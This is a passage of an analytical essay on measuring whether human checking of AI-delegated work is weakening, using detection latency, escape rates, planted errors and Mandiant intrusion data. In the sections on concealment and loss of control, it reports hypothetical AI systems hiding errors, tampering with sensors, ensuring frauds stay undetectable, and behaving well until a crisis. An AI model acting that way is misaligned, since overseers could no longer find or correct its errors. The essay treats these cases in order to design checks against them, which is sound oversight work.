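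Comments per line may have fallen because the code became cleaner or because reviewers raised problems elsewhere, so the fall does not prove that reviewers miss more errors. But people also reviewed a smaller share of changes where automation was heavier, which points to weaker inspection. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use than for the others. For accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of changes, it fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in a fixed set of active projects. A count of reviews would have shown no decline only for changes with no trace of AI use. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

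The second step assumes that errors have consequences and that somebody can trace those consequences back to the errors. When nobody can, an error is hard to find by either route.

The third step holds only for some kinds of work. A crash on a program's first run reveals the error faster than a reviewer could, but errors in strategy and forecasting don't show up so quickly. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, the host imagines Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive and trying to reward it for decisions that raise long-run profit. Ziegler replies that people could judge many such decisions reasonably well if they could look years ahead and nothing was working to mislead them. He thinks both conditions are missing for much of what people want from AI.

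Such delays become more serious as people delegate more. On the same podcast, AXRP (2021), Christiano compared a future society to an employer who has handed its work to 100 billion AI employees. He said people would eventually be unable to reverse the arrangement, because the AI systems doing most of the work would not want them to. Discovering an error after that point would not help.

### A model with two detection rates

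A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let i be the rate at which inspection finds errors that are still unfound, and c the rate at which their consequences reveal them. If both rates are constant,

mean latency = 1 / (i + c)

escape rate = c / (i + c)

In the model, an error counts as an escape if its consequences reveal it, since most consequences appear only once the work is in use. Inspection weakens across the first four rows of the table while c stays at 0.5 a year, and in the last two rows c changes instead.

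| Inspection rate (i) per year | Consequence rate (c) per year | Mean latency | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 months | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.8 months | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 24 months | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 months | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.8 months | 80% |

As inspection weakens, detection latency and escape rate both rise, as expected. With no inspection, every error found is an escape, and latency depends only on how quickly consequences appear.

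The model unrealistically lets inspection and consequences operate side by side from the start, but a version with a fixed handover point gives similar results. Suppose that review lasts a month and finds errors after half a month on average, and that the remaining errors are revealed by their consequences an average of two years after review ends. The mean latency is then about 3 months if review catches 90 percent of errors, 13 months if it catches half, and 25 months if it catches none.

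In the last two rows of the table, latency and the escape rate move in opposite directions. If consequences become harder to notice, perhaps because someone suppresses complaints, as in Christiano's example, c falls. Compared with the third row, latency rises from 12 months to 16, but the escape rate drops from 50 to 33 percent. If the public instead becomes suspicious and starts looking for errors, as Jedlička's argument suggests it might, c rises. Latency falls to 4.8 months and the escape rate rises to 80 percent. A manager who saw only the shorter latency might not realise how much of the checking outsiders were doing.

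Even when the argument holds, right truncation delays the signal, because errors that haven't been found yet are missing from the average. If the inspection rate has just fallen from 4 a year to 0.5, the errors found within a year of entry have an average latency of only 5 months. The true average of 12 months becomes visible only after several years.

### Errors that nobody ever recognises

The model so far assumes that somebody eventually finds every error. But suppose the consultancy's AI system advises a customer to expand into Spain when Poland would have been far more profitable. The customer makes a modest profit in Spain and is satisfied. Nobody works out what would have happened in Poland, so nobody recognises the advice as a mistake.

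An error that people cannot recognise counts towards neither detection latency nor the escape rate. If such errors became more common and nothing else changed, both measures would stay the same. They can even improve if the errors that become unrecognisable are ones people used to find late.

Suppose that 1,000 errors enter a firm's work every year. Inspection finds each easy error at a rate of 4 a year and each subtle one at a rate of 0.5 a year. Consequences reveal each error of either kind at a rate of 0.5 a year. The two measures in the table cover every error that anyone eventually finds.

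| | Easy errors | Subtle errors | Never recognised | Mean latency | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500 | 400 | 100 | 6.8 months | 28% |
| Some subtle errors become unrecognisable | 500 | 100 | 400 | 4.2 months | 18% |
| All of them do | 500 | 0 | 500 | 2.7 months | 11% |
| All of them do, and inspection weakens | 500 | 0 | 500 | 6.8 months | 28% |

In the third row, half of all errors are never recognised, five times as many as at first, yet both measures have improved by more than half. In the last row, the inspection rate for easy errors has also dropped, from 4 a year to about 1.3. The firm has become worse at finding easy errors and unable to recognise subtle ones, but both measures have returned to their starting values. The number of errors found has dropped from 900 to 500, which would look as if the firm were making fewer errors.

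The later stages of both scenarios consist largely of such errors. Kulveit and colleagues warn of harms that people cannot easily recognise in advance. The claim that latency lengthens best fits the earlier period Christiano describes, when people can still recognise a failing proxy but take longer to do so. After that, falling latency could mean either that people have regained control of the work or that they have lost it completely.

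### Could control fail without a warning?

Control could also fail too suddenly for a slow measure to help. In the second part of his essay, Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and make themselves useful while people can still stop them. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail during a war or a serious cyberattack, the disruption spreads, and people cannot recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

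If small errors build up first, latency could lengthen before the crisis. But if inspection stopped entirely and the crisis came a year later, the firm in the first model would have found only about a fifth of that year's errors by then. A system that deliberately behaved well until the crisis would also leave few errors to measure. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act. So a short latency for small errors gives limited reassurance about large ones.

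Work can also satisfy every agreed standard and still be bad. If a police force is judged only on reported crimes, it can improve its results by discouraging victims from reporting them, and its error log stays empty. The city could add a measure that the police do not control, such as a survey of residents about crimes they have experienced, and log any large gap between the survey and the reported figures as an error. This works only as long as somebody can make an independent comparison, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that many of the systems they discuss have no external reference point. Stricter standards would also make old work look faulty, as happened with the SPAC warrants.

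### Concealment and automated review

AI systems might also hide their errors. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a system that tampers with sensors so that their readings look good regardless of what happened. Checking those readings more often would not reveal the errors.

Penalising errors that are discovered late may not solve this. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano describes as worse than what he expects, people penalise their AI financial advisers if a fraud is discovered later. The systems learn to make sure nothing will look suspicious next year either. An organisation that trained its AI systems to keep detection latency low could have the same problem, because a system can lower the measured latency by ensuring that errors not found quickly are never found.

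Partial concealment would still show up in latency. If it halved both detection rates in the first row of the model, latency would double from 2.7 months to 5.3, but the escape rate would stay at 11 percent. Complete concealment would add to the errors that nobody recognises.

Chan and colleagues propose a more direct test that uses a form of planted error. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counts how often its own checks catch the sabotage. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial setting could change the system's behavior, and that the test cannot show whether a system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

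The most hopeful objection is that AI systems could take over the inspection. Chan and colleagues note that AI tools might review work more cheaply or effectively than people, and that companies can monitor AI agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. If such tools brought the inspection rate back to 4 a year, latency would return to 2.7 months and people would suffer fewer of the errors' consequences.

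With automated review, latency could stay short even while people lost the ability to evaluate the work themselves. They would then have little protection if the reviewing system failed or had the same blind spots as the system it reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues argue that automated review cannot replace human understanding unless it is proven adequate. Christiano warns that automated defences against influence-seeking systems could come under the same pressures as the systems they are meant to catch.

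A company could measure the two abilities separately by having people review a sample of work without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues propose going further with comprehension audits, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without using AI to produce their answers. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. The audits could reveal a loss of understanding before anyone has found an error, but they have not been tested in the real world, and a team that can explain its work may still have missed the mistakes in it.

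## Telling slipping evaluation from other causes of longer latency

Suppose the consultancy's average detection latency rises from three months to five. Its reviewers may have become worse at finding errors, but the firm may also have bought a better checking tool, moved into long-range forecasts or fallen behind with its reviews. Each of these causes affects the other measures differently.

| Cause | Detection latency | Escape rate | Outsider share | Planted errors missed |
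|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check less well | Rises | Rises | Rises | More |
| Better tools find old errors | Rises for this year's finds, but not for recent entry cohorts | Rises for old cohorts only | Falls if the firm runs the tools | Fewer with the tools, same without them |
| Work shifts to types whose errors surface slowly | Rises overall, but not within each type | May change overall, but not within each type | May change overall, but not within each type | Same within each type |
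| Volume grows and work waits for review | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| Volume grows and reviewers hurry | Rises | Rises | Rises | More |
| Customers report fewer errors | Rises or falls | Falls | Falls | Same |

Latency rises if customers take longer to report errors, but falls if they stop reporting the subtle ones altogether.

When reviewers hurry to keep up with growing volume, the effects are the same as those of weaker review. Security teams already face this pressure. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks researchers that these teams will need structural changes to handle their workload. To find out whether time is the problem, the consultancy can give its reviewers a fresh set of planted errors and no deadline. If they find as many as they used to, the consultancy needs more reviewers or fewer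 reports. If they still miss more than they used to, they may no longer understand the work well enough.

The loss of a few good reviewers can also increase latency. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that 117 reviewers of the Linux kernel catch bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else. This may be because they work on parts of the kernel where bugs surface quickly, but a firm should still check whether its best reviewers have left or changed roles.

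If a new AI system makes subtler errors but the firm keeps planting the old kinds, latency and the escape rate can rise while reviewers catch as many planted errors as before. Rechecking a random sample of work may find the new kinds.

### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, because they need only the log and the register of delegated work:

1. Compare entry cohorts at the same age, using the same definitions and standards. Set aside errors that share one cause, such as a rule change.
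2. Split the errors by type of work and severity. If latency has not risen within any type, a changed mix explains the overall rise.
3. Look at how people found the oldest errors. If a new tool or a special search found most of them, calculate latency again without them.
4. Compare how long work waited for review and how much time reviewers spent on each piece.
5. Check whether customers still use the work and still report errors at the usual rate.
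6. Test reviewers with planted errors, and recheck a random sample of finished work.

The firm should carry out the last step even if an earlier one seems to explain the rise, since several causes can operate at once. A firm that buys a better tool may also let its reviewers' skills decline.

### Why intrusions took longer to find in 2025

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins to computer systems and publishes the median dwell time each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection. Dwell time is a detection latency, although it measures intrusions rather than errors in delegated work. Mandiant also publishes who raised the alarm.

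| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, all cases | 11 days | 14 days |
| Median when the organisation found the intrusion itself | 10 days | 9 days |
| Median when someone else told it | 11 days | 25 days |
| Found by the organisation itself | 43% | 52% |
| Reported by an outside body | 43% | 34% |
| Revealed by the attackers | 14% | 14% |

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the overall medians and the shares. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the 2025 medians for each group and the 11 days for 2024. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives 26 days for outside bodies in 2024 and 5 days for attackers who announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. The 2024 figures agree if the 11 days cover both groups, and the 25 days for 2025 probably cover both too.

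Organisations found more intrusions themselves, and slightly faster, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had become worse at checking. The shift towards internal detection cannot explain the longer overall median either. An overall median lies between the medians of its groups, so with the 2024 medians of 10 and 11 days, no change in the share of cases detected internally could have produced a median of 14 days. The rise must come from the cases that organisations learned about from someone else.

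Mandiant attributes the longer dwell times to more espionage and more cases of North Koreans taking remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of intrusion had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the attacking groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 percent.

A rough calculation suggests that the larger share of long cases could be enough to explain the rise in the median. Suppose that Mandiant had 100 cases each year, including 8 long ones in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and that every long case lasted more than 14 days. The median would then fall just after the shortest 50 cases, all of them ordinary. Those 50 would be 54 percent of the 92 ordinary cases in 2024 and 60 percent of the 84 in 2025. If about 5 percent of ordinary cases last between 11 and 14 days, the change in mix would move the median from 11 to 14 days, even if nobody took longer to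 find either kind of intrusion. If 10 percent do, the change in mix would explain about half of the rise.

A changed mix is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the rise and fits the figures better than weaker checking does, but it is not proven. The 8 and 16 percent are shares of attacking groups, which may differ from the shares of cases, and the North Korean workers may add to them. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, says instead that attackers are probably getting better at evading defences, which would mean that intrusions of the same kind are taking longer to find. Medians for each type of attacker in both years would help to separate the two explanations.

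Some of the cases that take longest to detect are also hard to date. Intrusions that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days. By the time they discover such an intrusion, they may have deleted the records of how and when it began.

Mandiant's figures have no equivalent of planted errors, but the company advises organisations to hire red teams, testers who imitate attackers, and to measure how long security staff take to notice them. Running the same test in both years would show more directly whether the organisations' ability to detect intrusions had changed.

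### One firm's clients

Mandiant's data cover only intrusions it investigated, so the median can change when different organisations hire the company. High-tech companies accounted for 10.6 percent of its investigations in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025, while the financial sector's share fell from 17.4 to 14.6 percent.

Other security firms report shorter delays. According to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025), the median in 2024 was seven days at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, down from 13 the year before. At Sophos it was two days. The Sophos figure combines customers it monitors continuously with organisations that called it in to deal with an attack. For the second group alone, the median was seven days. Sophos (2025) concludes that organisations with proactive monitoring detect attacks faster, which is plausible, though the company sells such monitoring.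 If Sophos gained more monitored customers, its overall median would fall without any organisation detecting attacks faster.

The mix of attacks probably contributed to earlier improvements too. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days about 15 years ago to 11 in 2024. It attributes the fall to better monitoring and to attacks such as ransomware, which victims discover quickly. Ransomware attackers want their victims to notice them, and in 44 percent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers told the victim.

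### Old flaws that AI tools found

Average latency can also rise because detection has improved and is finding older errors. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated testing tools had missed. These are the company's own accounts of its product, but others can check a flaw's age fairly easily once the developers have published a fix.

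A firm with an old backlog could see the same effect. Suppose that it normally finds 100 errors a year, one year after entry on average. A new AI tool halves that to six months and also uncovers 10 errors that are 15 years old. The average latency becomes

(100 × 0.5 + 10 × 15) / 110 = 1.8 years

Detection latency has nearly doubled, although the firm now finds new errors twice as fast and has removed ten old ones that might have lasted years longer. The escape rate for this year's finds also rises, because all ten passed the handover point long ago. These old errors are evidence that earlier checks were weaker than the firm thought, not that current checks are getting worse.

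The Linux data contain a similar backlog. Qu found that 60 percent of the bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025 were less than two years old, but 18 percent had been in the kernel for five to ten years and 6.5 percent for longer. The backlog was concentrated in certain parts of the code. Networking bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 5.2 years on average, compared with 2.9 over the full history, while the average for graphics bugs was 1.4 years in both periods. A general decline in checking would probably have raised the graphics average too. The records start in 2005, which may explain part of the networking gap.

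The number of errors found is another clue to the cause. Better tools increase it, whereas weaker review reduces it, at least at first. If latency and the number of errors found both rise, a firm should check how people found the oldest errors before it blames the reviewers.

### How many planted errors are enough

Planted errors are the clearest test of whether reviewers are getting worse, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose people normally find 60 percent of planted errors within 90 days. The errors would have to be in work that stays inside the organisation for that long, such as an internal handbook or unreleased code.

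At a constant detection rate, 40 percent of the errors remain unfound after 90 days. Halving the rate has the same effect as halving the time available, so the share still unfound after 90 days rises to the square root of 0.4, or 63 percent, and people find only 37 percent.

The number of planted errors needed in each of two periods to show such a change is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

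Here p₁ is the share found in the first period (0.60), p₂ is the share found in the second (0.368 before rounding), and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so chance alone produces an apparent change in one comparison in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so four comparisons in five detect a real change of this size. The result is 72 planted errors per period.

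| Fall in the detection rate | Share found within 90 days | Planted errors needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 72 |
| 33% | 46% | 191 |
| 25% | 50% | 366 |
| 10% | 56% | About 2,600 |

A medium-sized firm could plant 72 errors a quarter, but few could plant 2,600. Comparing one year with the next would therefore miss a decline of 10 percent a year, and the firm would do better to compare each period with a fixed baseline from several years earlier. After seven years at that rate, the detection rate would have fallen by about half.

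The calculation also treats every planted error as an independent test, but 12 errors given to the same tired reviewer are not independent. If six reviewers check 12 errors each and results for the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, the firm needs about 112 errors instead of 72. Using the same reviewers in both periods would offset some of this increase. To report results for severe errors separately, the firm would need a full set of severe planted errors.

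Repeated comparisons also make a false alarm more likely. A firm that compares every quarter with a baseline for three years makes 12 comparisons, and the chance that at least one wrongly shows a significant decline is roughly one in four. One bad quarter is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that reviewers have got worse.

### How late the warning comes

Suppose the detection rate halves on 1 January. The firm plants 72 errors between January and March and gives people 90 days to find each one, so the results are complete only at the end of June. If it delivers 1,000 reports a year, about 500 will have gone out under the weaker checks by then. The comparison also has a one-in-five chance of missing the change, in which case the firm must wait until the end of September for the next results.

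Planting errors in drafts for ordinary review produces a result sooner, because the review is over within days. The firm could have its result by the end of March, but it would cover only the checks before handover.

Real errors take longer still, because the firm has to compare cohorts at the same age. If it compares them at one year, the cohort that entered between January and March is not complete until the end of the following March, 15 months after the detection rate fell.

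The simple average latency of the errors found each month is available immediately, but it changes slowly. The table assumes that 100 errors enter the work every month and that people eventually find all of them. The detection rate starts at the same value as in the planted-error example and later halves.

| Time since the detection rate halved | Errors found per month | Average latency of those errors |
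|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 98 days |
| Immediately after | 50 | 98 days |
| 3 months | 68 | 109 days |
| 6 months | 80 | 127 days |
| 1 year | 92 | 157 days |
| 2 years | 99 | 186 days |

The true average latency has doubled to 196 days, but after three months the observed average is only 11 days higher. With 100 errors found a month, chance alone can easily move the observed average by 10 days.

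The first visible sign of weaker checking is a sudden drop in the number of errors found, which a manager could easily mistake for better work. The number then rises again as unfound errors accumulate. By the time latency has clearly risen, it is nearly back to normal, and the firm has about twice as many unfound errors as before.

### What to report together

Each measure can mislead on its own, so a firm should report them side by side for each entry cohort, broken down by type of work and severity. This invented example covers severe errors in the consultancy's market reports, with both cohorts counted six months after handover.

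| Severe errors in market reports | Earlier cohort | Later cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Reports handed over | 400 | 600 |
| Errors found | 40 | 42 |
| Average latency of those errors | 30 days | 41 days |
| Found after handover | 8 of 40 (20%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| First found by outsiders | 5 of 40 (13%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |
| Planted errors missed | 29 of 72 (40%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| New errors in a random recheck of 60 reports | 2 | 6 |

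The number of errors found per 100 reports fell from 10 to 7, but the firm found almost the same total in both cohorts, so a manager who saw only the log might miss the change. Reviewers also missed more of the planted errors, which makes it unlikely that the reports had simply improved. That rise is too large to attribute to chance. Each of the other changes could be due to chance, but they all point towards weaker review.

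The volume of reports also rose by half, so the firm's next step is to run the test without a deadline. If reviewers then find about 60 percent of a similar set of planted errors, they can still recognise the errors and only lack time.

The firm should decide in advance what will prompt a closer look. Bodkin and colleagues are right that these measures have no natural threshold, so any trigger is partly a matter of judgment, but one chosen beforehand is harder to explain away. Reasonable triggers would be:

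- reviewers miss significantly more planted errors than in the baseline period;
- latency or the escape rate, measured at the same age, rises in two successive cohorts of the same type of work;
- the number of errors found per report falls by a third, and no random recheck has shown that the reports improved;
- a random recheck finds more errors in the sampled reports than reviewers and customers had found in them;
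- an outsider finds a severe error that has been in use for longer than a limit the firm has set.

The last trigger needs only one case. A single case is weak evidence of a trend, but a severe error that went undetected for months may have spread into other work, and the firm can learn which checks missed it.

A closer look would normally begin with a larger random recheck by someone who took no part in the original reviews, followed by a new set of planted errors based on what that person finds. Because any warning comes months late, the firm should also recheck work it has already delivered, starting with the reports where a mistake would harm the customer most. Until the results are in, it would be sensible to give the AI system only as much work of that type as reviewers can check carefully.
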